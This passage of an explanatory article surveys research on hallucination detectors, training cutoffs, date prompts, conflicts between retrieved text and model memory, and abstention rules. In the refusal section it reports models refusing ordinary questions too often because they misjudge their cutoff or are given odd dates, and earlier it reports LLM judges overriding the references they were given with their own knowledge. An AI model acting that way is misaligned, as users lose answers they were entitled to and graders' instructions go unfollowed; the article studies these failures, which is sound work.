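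Instructions helped only partly when Lee and colleagues tested them on GPT-4o, whose accuracy on SciQ had fallen by 48.7 points. Explicitly telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the fall to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the wrong references were plausible. The researchers read the reasoning from 50 cases where it had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

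Using a larger model did not reliably help either, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The two best judges in the table, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen, are both built to reason before answering. Judges also accepted swapped references more often for facts that change quickly, perhaps because their memory of such facts is weaker. This is mildly encouraging for claims about news.

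*Task Matters* supports the opposite conclusion. Sun and colleagues told six models to answer only from a passage. When the passage contradicted what the models had learned in an implausible way, GPT-5.2 had the largest loss, about 31 points. The other five were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that bias in language-model judges may therefore be worse in stronger models.

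Their evidence for this is indirect. They didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and their evidence on judging comes from 50 answers graded by GPT-4o, which agreed with people less than people agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). They also cite that GPT-5.2 did much worse when told to answer from memory, but there the model followed the passage too much, which is the opposite of the failure Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence about judging, though it doesn't show that newer models handle every task of this kind.

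GPT-5 had the simpler task of matching one short answer against another, while GPT-5.2 had to read a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. A detector can use the simpler task by getting the closed-book answer in one call and asking in a second call only whether that answer and the claim are compatible.

### What it takes to decide a conflict

Once a detector has found a contradiction, it is tempting to go on and settle it. *Don't Pick a Winner*, from October 2026, is about when this is possible. Pham and Tran consider a model that answers a question with the help of a retrieved text. The text gives one answer and the model's memory gives another, so at most one is right. Let E be whatever evidence the system has. Then, among conflicts,

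P(text right | E) / P(memory right | E) = [P(text right) / P(memory right)] × [P(E | text right) / P(E | memory right)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which depend on where the system is used. The second measures how well the evidence separates the two possibilities. If texts are right in 60% of conflicts and memory in 30%, with both wrong in the rest, the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the text. Evidence that is four times as common when memory is right would shift the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of memory.

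The Jensen–Shannon divergence is poor evidence because it is symmetric. In the Ruiz example, the probabilities were 90% and 10% without the claim, and 20% and 80% with it. Swapping the two pairs leaves the divergence at 0.275. A correct text that contradicts a wrong memory can therefore produce the same value as a wrong text that contradicts a correct memory. If each value is equally common in both kinds of case, the second ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

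Pham and Tran make this condition explicit in their proof. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee it. If a model were surer of its correct memories than of its wrong ones, a large divergence might be a sign that memory was right. Researchers would have to measure whether this happens.

Their other argument concerns systems that always treat conflicts in the same way, for example by following the text. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention scores 0. Let π be the share of texts that are right. If settings differ only in π, the average score of a fixed rule is

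S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every text is right and S(0) its score when every text is wrong. This is a straight line. A system that knows π can switch to whichever rule is best at that point, so its best attainable score follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is a convex curve, and no line ever rises above it. A fixed rule may touch the curve where its favourite source is reliable, but it falls below the curve wherever another rule would do better.

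### The test on GRACE

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test this. It pairs each question about facts in Wikidata, an open database, with four versions of the relevant facts: one with the right answer, one with no answer, one with a wrong answer, and one with both the right and wrong answers. For "Who is the writer of The Double Helix?", the wrong answer is Vladimir Lenin. The question and the model's memory stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the supplied facts.

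AdaCAD gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, and pushes those predictions further in the same direction. In tests on wrong texts with Llama-3.1-8B, the average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, both averages were 0.169.

The divergence was higher with the wrong text than with the correct one for 68% of questions, but it did not show whether the model had a correct answer of its own. The second result covers only wrong texts, so it addresses only part of the proof's condition, which also concerns conflicts in which the text is right.

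In 267 cases, Llama could answer correctly on its own and the text was wrong. A plain reader, the same model given only the question and the text, answered wrongly in 19.9% of these cases and mostly declined to answer. AdaCAD, which puts extra weight on the text, answered wrongly in 69.7%. The two were right about equally often (12.0% and 12.7%), so the extra weight turned abstentions into errors. When the texts were correct, the same weighting gave AdaCAD the highest score of any method on Llama.

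Pham and Tran's own system supplies the two missing ingredients. It asks the model six times to list what it knows about the question as short notes, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reports what the text says, what it remembers and whether the two conflict. Finally, a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability, adjusts it for the prior, and commits to an answer only if one is more likely right than wrong. The adjustment for an answer taken from the text is

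new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share of correct texts in training, 0.25, and π is the share that the operator expects in use. An answer with even odds at 0.25 has odds of 27 to 1 if the operator expects 90% of the texts to be right.

The table shows average points per 100 questions with Qwen. The figures for the plain reader and for Astute RAG, a method that relies on the model's memory, come from applying the straight-line formula to their scores on all-correct and all-wrong texts.

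| Texts that are right | Plain reader | Astute RAG | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −30 | 4 | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| 90% | 57 | 35 | 62 |

The plain reader does better than Astute RAG when most texts are right, and worse when half or more are wrong. Pham and Tran's system beats both, but it had the advantage of being given the true share of correct texts, which an operator would have to estimate. Most of its gain came from the notes. Across all four versions of the text, it scored 45.3 with the notes and 23.6 without them, while the plain reader scored 22.6.

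The gain disappears when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about American housing law, Qwen's answers from memory were wrong about 60% of the time. With the prior at 0.25, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Setting the prior to 0.99, which is almost the same as following the text, raised its score to 8.8.

A similar loss occurred on GRACE itself. On 56 questions about organisations, including who owns or runs them, the Qwen system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the text was correct. Pham and Tran attribute this to the model's memories being out of date while the database was current. The conflict label is meant to prevent this mistake, which the system made despite having calibrated confidence and an explicit prior.

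### Putting a claim in place of the text

Pham and Tran's theory is about a retrieved text and a model's memory, whereas a hallucination detector has a claim in place of the text. The posterior-odds equation still applies because it is Bayes' rule, which holds for any two answers that cannot both be right. To decide between a claim and a memory, a detector needs a prior and evidence that favours one side. The size of the disagreement can serve as that evidence only if someone shows that it differs between true and false claims.

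The argument against fixed rules also applies to a detector that calls every contradicting claim false. In the invented example, about 91% of the medieval history claims that contradicted the model were false, so calling them all false would score 0.91 − 0.09, or 0.82 points per claim. For recent changes of office, only 25% were false, and the same rule would lose half a point per claim. The conflict label scores 0 in both settings because it doesn't classify the claim as true or false, so it avoids the loss on changes of office but gives up the gain on medieval history.

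The straight-line formula transfers less well because it assumes that settings differ only in how often the text is right. In both of those examples, one claim in five was false, but the model's memory was out of date more often in one than in the other. A detector therefore needs estimates of both how many claims are true and how reliable its memory is on each subject.

A detector also has less information for judging a bare claim than a retrieved text. The operator of a search system can check how often a given database or newspaper has been right and set the prior accordingly, but a sentence pasted into a chat window may have no known source. If the detector's own model wrote the sentence, the claim and the model's memory are not independent evidence. The model may have learned the same mistake it wrote, and then the detector will find no conflict to report.

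Pham and Tran came close to testing the conflict label directly when they counted how often their system reported a conflict between the text and the model's knowledge. With Qwen, it reported one for 76.9% of the wrong texts and 12.7% of the correct ones. With Llama, the rates were 45.6% and 14.2%. If one text in five is wrong, a reported conflict raises the probability of an error from 20% to about 60% with Qwen and about 45% with Llama.

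That result is a good reason to check a claim, but it is far too weak to justify calling the claim "false". It probably also overstates how well a detector would do on news, because the facts were mostly ones a model could have learned and some of the planted errors were absurd. George Washington was the wrong answer in 15% of the wrong texts. True claims about recent changes of office would contradict the model much more often than 12.7% of the time.

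For news, prices and laws, Pham and Tran recommend a prior of at least 0.9 in favour of the text, because the text is usually newer than what the model learned. A detector cannot simply copy this setting, because their advice assumes a source that is normally current and reliable, and the claims a detector checks can come from anyone.

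## Today's date, the claim's date and the training cutoff

In early December 2026, a detector checks the claim that Ana Ruiz became a country's president on 14 October. Its model learned in training that someone else holds the office. How much this contradiction counts against the claim depends on today's date, the claim's date and the reference time.

Today's date limits how much news can be missing from the model's training data. If the data end in June and today is 5 December, more than five months of news may be missing. On 5 July, only a few days would be missing, so a contradiction about the presidency would be much stronger evidence that the claim is false.

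The claim's date determines whether the model could have learned of the matter. The relevant date is when the matter became public, which can be long after the event, as with the corrected death toll of the 1950 factory fire. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) give every fact f such a date, τ(f), which is when people could first verify it.

Whether a claim is true can depend on the reference time. "Ana Ruiz is president" is false as of September 2026 and true as of November. Someone reading this morning's news needs a verdict as of today, while an editor checking a 2019 article for mistakes may need one as of 2019. For the editor, a model with a June 2026 cutoff is hardly out of date.

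### A rule for the cutoff label

A program can work out the cutoff label from dates without asking the model anything. It needs the published cutoff C, the model's release date R, a margin of error m, and the earliest and latest dates on which the matter could have become public. The rule is:

- latest ≤ C − m: no cutoff label
- earliest > R: "after the training cutoff"
- anything else: "possibly after the training cutoff"

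The program can drop "possibly" for anything that became public after the model's release date, because training was over by then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls the release date a strict upper bound on the cutoff, except when a developer puts newer facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message.

The latest date can be no later than today, because nothing can have become public after today. For a claim about a lasting state of affairs, such as who holds an office, the latest date is the reference time, because the claim depends on every change up to then. "Ana Ruiz is president" therefore gets the label "possibly after the training cutoff" if the reference time is today, but a claim about who was president in 2019 does not. Applied mechanically, the rule would also label "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris",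 so the detector has to exempt facts that hardly ever change, and dates alone cannot identify them.

The table applies the rule to Claude Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September. A three-month margin, counted back from 30 June, puts C − m at 30 March 2026. The ferry and the president are fictional.

| Claim | Became public | Cutoff label |
|---|---|---|
| US forces captured Nicolás Maduro | 3 January 2026 | None |
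| A ferry sank off a certain island | 20 May 2026 | Possibly after the training cutoff |
| Ana Ruiz became president | 14 October 2026 | After the training cutoff |

The ChatGPT version that *Wired* asked about Maduro was already in use on the day of the raid, so for that model the rule would label all three claims "after the training cutoff". That would have been a far better reply than "That didn't happen". A detector with this label can still use older knowledge when that is enough to judge a claim, as with last week's "confirmation" that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

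### How wide the margin should be

Developers' cutoff dates are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured where it ends using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method then searched the scores in date order for sudden drops.

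| Model | Developer's cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

If only the last drop matters, a margin of three months is enough for every model here except GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores fell ten months before its official cutoff. The earlier drops are harder to handle. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Its failure to recognise an event from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence that the event did not happen than its failure to recognise one from 2022, even though both dates came before the cutoff. Some of the decline may be caution, because the prompt told models to write "I don't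 know" if they did not know, and Sonnet 4 declined to answer 46.8% of the questions from the middle period, compared with 28.7% of the earlier ones.

A wider margin attaches the label to more claims that the model could have judged well from memory. Developers can keep the margin narrow by measuring each model instead of using one margin for all. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace this measurement, because the answer can be wrong. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, about two years before its measured drop.

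Another way to estimate a model's cutoff is to look at its verb tenses. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the opening words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years. A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, and one that continues with "will" treats it as future. For each year, the researchers compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the second total is larger is the model's associative current year, the present year its verb tenses imply.

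The method was tested on 13 base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. Adding months to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but it made one model's implied date January 2029, five years too late. The method is useful when a model's developer publishes no cutoff, if the tester can see the model's word probabilities. A ten-month error is still large for deciding whether a claim from this spring falls before or after a June cutoff.

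### Telling the model the date

A developer could tell the model today's date and let it work out what it might have missed, instead of computing the label in software. Many models already receive the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI come with formatting code that inserts a date, almost always today's, before the user's message. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the date appears directly below the model's knowledge cutoff.

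Repeating a date is different from using it. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the associative current year with a declarative one, the year a model gives when asked. They measured the declarative year by averaging the answers to ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the current year that begins with the year. They then put "The current year is" followed by a target year in the system prompt, for every year from 1900 to 2250.

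After training with a system prompt of this kind, OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, gave the target year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in 1.7%. When the prompt set the year to 1988, the model answered 1988, but its tenses still implied that the present was 2022. Editing the model's parameters could change either the stated year or the implied one, but no single edit changed both.

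The gap varies between models. Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B always gave the target year, but the tenses matched in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model and 1.1% for the 9B model. Gemma3-4B gave the target year in 23.1% of cases, fewer than the 39.9% in which its tenses matched.

The 1.7% may also overstate the problem for a detector, which needs to move its model's sense of the present forward by only a year or two. OLMo2-1B's implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, whatever the prompt, so only 12 of the 351 target years could have matched. About 6 did, and some of those may have matched by chance.

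A detector's model that is told it is December 2026 may repeat the date correctly and still treat its June information as current. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested which verb a model chooses after "In 2026 there". They did not test fact-checking, where a model might have to consider whether a president has left office. Their result is still a reason to test a date prompt before relying on it, and to calculate the cutoff label outside the model.

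In an early test, reported in *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on monthly changes to Wikipedia and found that putting phrases such as "As of May 2023" in front of questions lowered accuracy. When a question asked for a date, the models tended to repeat the one in the prompt. But these models had 737 million parameters and, working from memory, got fewer than 6% of the questions exactly right even without the phrase, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

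The most direct recent evidence comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Some questions, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free or whether Apple Vision Pro has a Formula 1 app, include no date, but a new policy or product could change the answer. Niwa and colleagues estimate that this applies to 46% of their questions. Three annotators therefore judged each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info" as of a recorded reference time, normally the day the researchers collected the evidence.

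Six models then judged 1,738 of the claims, with and without the reference time in the prompt. They were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets 0.313. When the models worked from memory alone, adding the date lowered five of the six scores by 0.001 to 0.026 and raised GPT-5.1's by 0.008. The largest change in any setting was a gain of 0.063, for a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 when it could read up to ten web pages. The date made a statistically significant difference in at least one setting for three of the models, but in none for the other three, which included GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

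So a date alone did not make these models better closed-book fact-checkers. It may still have led them to wrongly reject fewer new claims, since macro-F1 combines that error with all the others and could hide the improvement. The questions also came from a collection published in 2024, so the models had probably learned about many of the topics in training. A better test for the cutoff label would separate claims from before and after each model's cutoff and count the true claims that the model rejects.

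Wording also affects how well a model follows a request to ignore what it learned after some past date. Ding and colleagues compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with an explicit instruction to use only information available before that date. The explicit instruction worked better, and placing it before the question worked better than placing it after. A detector has the reverse problem, because its model needs to allow for things it has not learned. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to state the limits of the model's knowledge explicitly rather than write "today is 5 December 2026".

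Changing the date in the prompt can also alter answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models questions in general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, and varied only the date. When they compared answers under two different dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% switched between right and wrong. Accuracy changed by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. When a language model acted as a judge, its verdicts also depended on the date.

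If adding today's date to a detector's prompt changes 5% of its verdicts, the detector still may not be reasoning about time, because replacing one date with another can have as large an effect. To find out, a developer would need to try several dates and check whether the changes are concentrated among recent claims. Recording the date with each verdict would also help, because nobody can reproduce the verdict without it. None of the 11 widely used evaluation systems that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

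Models sometimes refuse to answer because of the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two accounts from 2025, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the programmer Simon Willison, in connection with models that refuse too often because they misidentify their cutoff. Zahran and colleagues provoked refusals by searching the years 0 to 9999 for the most disruptive dates. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on general-knowledge questions by 36.5 points, and they attribute the Llama models' losses mostly to refusals that the date triggered. All the dates that caused significant losses were far from 2024–2026, so an ordinary date is unlikely to have such a large effect on these models.

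Developers can also add the missing facts to the prompt. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which relies on a second-hand account, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude.ai named Donald Trump as the current US president and gave the date of his inauguration in January 2025. The model's cutoff was November 2024. Such a sentence can prevent a conspicuous error, but no developer can list every office that has changed hands. The experiments by van Adrichem, Niwa, Zahran and their colleagues tested years and dates, not added facts.

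### Dating the claim

To apply the cutoff label, a detector also needs to establish when the event in the claim became public. It can read a date in the text, work out a phrase such as "last week" from the document's date, prompt its model for the date of the event, or search for the first report.

Asking the model for an event's date works best when it knows the event well and a rough date is enough. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages for individual years. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of them and the right day for 56.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year for 52.8% and the right day for 13.0%. Its dates tended to be too recent, and its worst guess was off by more than 300 years.

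Knowing the year is enough to place a battle in 1815 before the cutoff, but for an event in 2026 and a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the detector needs at least the right month. Newer models probably date known events better than these did, but no model can recall the date of something that happened after its training. It may instead give the date of an earlier event of the same kind, such as the previous election, and the detector would then omit the "possibly after the training cutoff" label from a claim that should have it.

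Relative dates also cause errors. When Wallat and colleagues replaced the year in a question with a phrase such as "5 years ago", the models gave wrong answers to between 28% and 50% of the questions they had previously got right. The researchers had calculated each phrase from the year the model gave as the current one, so a wrong idea of today's date does not explain these errors. Software can avoid much of this problem by converting phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates before passing the claim to the model.

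A post may be newer than the event it describes. Suppose someone posts in December 2026 that a company has "just recalled" a heater that it recalled in 2019. A detector that uses the post's date would label the claim as possibly after the cutoff and discount a memory of the 2019 recall that could have exposed the error. Using the event's date causes the opposite mistake, as with the factory fire. A detector should therefore record the dates of the event, the post and the first report separately, and leave the last one blank if it does not know it.

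Two methods from May 2026 check when each fact became public. Their purpose is backtesting, which means testing a forecaster on past events. A backtest is valid only if the model does not use anything that it learned about later events. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, make the model list its evidence as separate claims, each with a source date. Another program adjusts any implausible date, and a claim breaks the rule if

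adjusted source date > cutoff of the exercise

The cutoff label requires essentially the same comparison, but here the researchers chose the cutoff date instead of using the end of the model's training.

When the models only had an instruction in the prompt, between 2.1% and 12.7% of claims broke the rule. Training with this check reduced that share to between 0.6% and 3.7%. The check also raised few false alarms, flagging at most 0.7% of claims on questions about events too recent for the models to know. But those models had learned about most of the events in the main test, so they could often supply a sensible date. A detector checking an unfamiliar claim about last week can't rely on such knowledge.

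Zhang and Stadie's tests also show that the date on a web page can be misleading. They gave models a search tool that was supposed to return only pages from before the cutoff. On a task about athletes' salaries, the tool raised Qwen3-30B's share of rule-breaking claims from 8.1% to 18.2%, because it returned contract details from after the cutoff. With a newer model, it lowered the share from 11.9% to 3.7%. A date filter is therefore useful as a first step, but the detector still has to check the dates of the facts on the page.

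Ding and colleagues train a model to check an answer against a stated cutoff by explaining which facts came later and then giving a verdict. This reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B revealed a later outcome from 76.75% of questions to 0.75%. Without such training, even strong models had trouble near the cutoff. GPT-5.4 revealed the outcome of 49.6% of events when the cutoff was one day before the event, but only 7.2% when it was 30 days before. The measure counts every correct answer as a leak, so some of the one-day leaks may be good predictions, but the result still suggests that a cutoff label should allow a margin around the date.

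### Judging a document as of a date

Models handle dates much better when they are given the relevant ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. A newer RFC often replaces an older one. The researchers asked which document specified something as of a given date, and had language models judge an answer that cited the older RFC. That answer was correct only if the date fell before the replacement.

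The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. When the older RFC was the right answer, three of the four judges never flagged it as outdated, in 48 cases each, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 3 cases. These judges could evidently apply a reference time. An open 32-billion-parameter model, tested only in a pilot, flagged almost every old citation regardless of its date.

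The judges were less reliable when they also had an incomplete record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated RFCs as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught, counting a catch only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
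|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"No replacement recorded" was true, but Shah and colleagues' judges seemed to take it as a sign that no replacement existed. A closed-book detector makes a similar mistake when its model has no record of a new president and it concludes that the old one is still in office. The comparison is not exact, because Shah and colleagues' record was text in the prompt, while a closed-book detector relies on its model's memory.

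Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored nearly all the lost catches for three of them. This is encouraging for the cutoff label, which gives a similar warning about memory. But the warning also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 older RFCs that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the record and no warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini called none of these replaced. With the warning, GPT-5.5 called 8 of them replaced and Gemini called 6, the same numbers as when they had no record. They had apparently stopped using the record, including the parts that were right.

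In a smaller follow-up, the judges could also report that the record conflicted with the evidence, much as a detector might report a conflict with prior knowledge. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, most of which it had previously passed without comment. Gemma used the option only 3 times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. The judges almost never used it on correct answers, so a conflict report from Gemini was a good sign of a real problem.

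## Declining to give a verdict

When a detector's model contradicts a claim, the detector can give no verdict instead of calling the claim false. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, gives a rule for when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. The machine can name the pattern or reject the case for someone to inspect. It should reject the case when even the most likely answer is too likely to be wrong.

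### Three costs and two thresholds

Let q be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the detector has to go on. Correct verdicts cost nothing, and the other outcomes have three costs:

- r for rejecting a true claim
- p for passing a false one
- a for abstaining

"False" is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is r × q. The expected cost of "true" is p × (1 − q), and abstaining always costs a. "False" is therefore cheaper than abstaining when q < a/r, and "true" is cheaper when q > 1 − a/p. This gives the rule:

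- q below a/r: "false"
- q above 1 − a/p: "true"
- q in between: no verdict

The middle range exists only if a, the penalty for abstaining, is less than rp/(r + p). If a is greater, the detector should always give a verdict, switching from "false" to "true" at q = p/(r + p). When both errors have a penalty of 1, the limit is 0.5, because tossing a coin also has an average penalty of 0.5.

In an invented example, a model working from memory flags 90% of false claims, whatever their date. It also flags 10% of true claims from before its training cutoff and 70% of true claims from after it. Half of all claims are true. For a flagged claim, Bayes' rule gives

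before the cutoff: q = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

after the cutoff: q = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

The table shows the best output for a flagged claim when both errors have a penalty of 1. The last row differs only in assuming that 80% of recent claims are true.

| Flagged claim | q | Cost of "false" | Cost of "true" | Best output if abstaining costs 0.2 | Best output if abstaining costs 0.5 |
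|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, half true | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | "False" | "False" |
| After the cutoff, half true | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 | No verdict | "False" |
| After the cutoff, 80% true | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.24 | No verdict | "True" |

The model flags recent false claims only 1.3 times as often as recent true ones, so a flag is weak evidence that a recent claim is false. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5, the best output for a flagged recent claim is "false" when 50% of recent claims are true, but "true" when 80% are. An operator who had to choose between the two verdicts would therefore need a good estimate of how many recent claims are true. A rougher estimate is enough to justify abstaining when the penalty is lower. At 0.2, abstaining is the best response to a flagged recent claim as long as between about 24% and 84% of recent claims are true.

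If half of recent claims are true, a recent claim that the model does not flag has a q of 0.75, which is also in the middle range, so the detector would give no verdict on any recent claim. The loss would be 0.20 per claim, half the 0.40 from following the flags, but the detector would no longer help anyone judge the news.

The example also shows why a detector needs dates. If half the claims are recent and the detector cannot identify them, every flagged claim has a q of about 0.31. The detector would abstain on every flagged claim, including old ones it could have called false with 90% confidence. Its average loss would be 0.18 per claim, compared with 0.15 for a detector that has the dates.

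The penalties depend on how the verdict is used. If a citation checker deletes every source it rejects, a wrongful rejection might carry a penalty of 4 instead of 1. If the penalty for abstaining stays at 0.2, the checker should report "false" only when q is below 0.05, so it would abstain even on the flagged claims from before the cutoff. For scientific claims, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) instead treats endorsing an unsupported claim as worse than rejecting a supported one, and sets the penalty for abstaining at zero. Under Chow's rule, a penalty of zero would mean abstaining whenever there was any doubt. The paper avoids this by minimising errors subject to a limit on how much the system may abstain.

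### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Researchers often have no agreed way to weigh a wrong answer against no answer, so they report both coverage, which is the share of cases that get an answer, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answered cases. Raising the confidence a system requires before it answers usually lowers both.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single score can be. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the first is wrong on 0.05% and right on 4.95%, while the second is wrong on 8% and right on 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most sure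 of, and even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones.

If the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions are known, researchers can use Chow's approach to choose between the models. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the second model has the lower overall penalty whenever the penalty for abstaining is above about 0.11. But researchers have to compare the models at the same coverage to find out which is better at choosing when to abstain.

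Zhang and colleagues did this for two approaches. In abstention training, a model learns to answer and to decline at the same time. In selective answering, the model always writes an answer, and separate software withholds it if a confidence score is too low. At coverage k, the error rate among answered questions is

error = e₀/k − G − [(1 − k)/k] × D

Here e₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

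For example, a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 50 answers, of which 35 were wrong. D is 0.7, and 5 of the remaining 50 answers (10%) are wrong. If training also corrects 3 of those 5, the error rate falls to 4%, but the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

TruthRL is a training method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL models declined to answer, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong on average. The figure was 84.6% when the decision to abstain was based on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary and requires no training. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because the models had learned to answer better.

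Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly and used a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. The table gives average error rates among answered questions. Within each row, all three systems answered the same share of questions.

| Abstention training method | Error after abstention training | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
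|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The separate score lets a detector's operator set one threshold for old claims and another for recent ones. Abstention training offers much less control. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

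These tests used questions from datasets published between 2017 and 2023 and did not separate questions from before and after the cutoff, so they do not show how well either approach handles recent news.

### Checking for support before answering

A model can also assess what it knows before it answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) introduces a method in which the model lists the information it needs to answer the question, gives each item a confidence score from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average score reaches a threshold.

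Şenol tested the method on 11 models with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models answered every question and got 13.1% wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, and every model improved.

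Part of this reduction comes from answering fewer questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut wrong answers from 13.1% to about 11.5%. The method did better than that, but only 31.3% of its abstentions were on questions the model had got wrong with ordinary reasoning. In the other 68.7%, it withheld a correct answer. Abstaining is worthwhile here only if it does less than about a third as much harm as a wrong answer.

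On 300 ordinary factual questions with five models, the method reduced wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions while answering 83.0% of them. Both tests compare the method with a model that always answers. Şenol did not test whether a simple confidence score would do as well while answering the same share of questions, which matters because the method needs three calls to the model instead of one.

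Operators also cannot use the confidence scores as probabilities in Chow's rule. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 only reduced coverage on TruthfulQA from 94.5% to 94.3%, because most scores were above 0.70.

### How often fact-checking models decline

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The claims were in 30 languages and dated from 2007 to 2024. The researchers asked the models to answer "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if they could not reach one.

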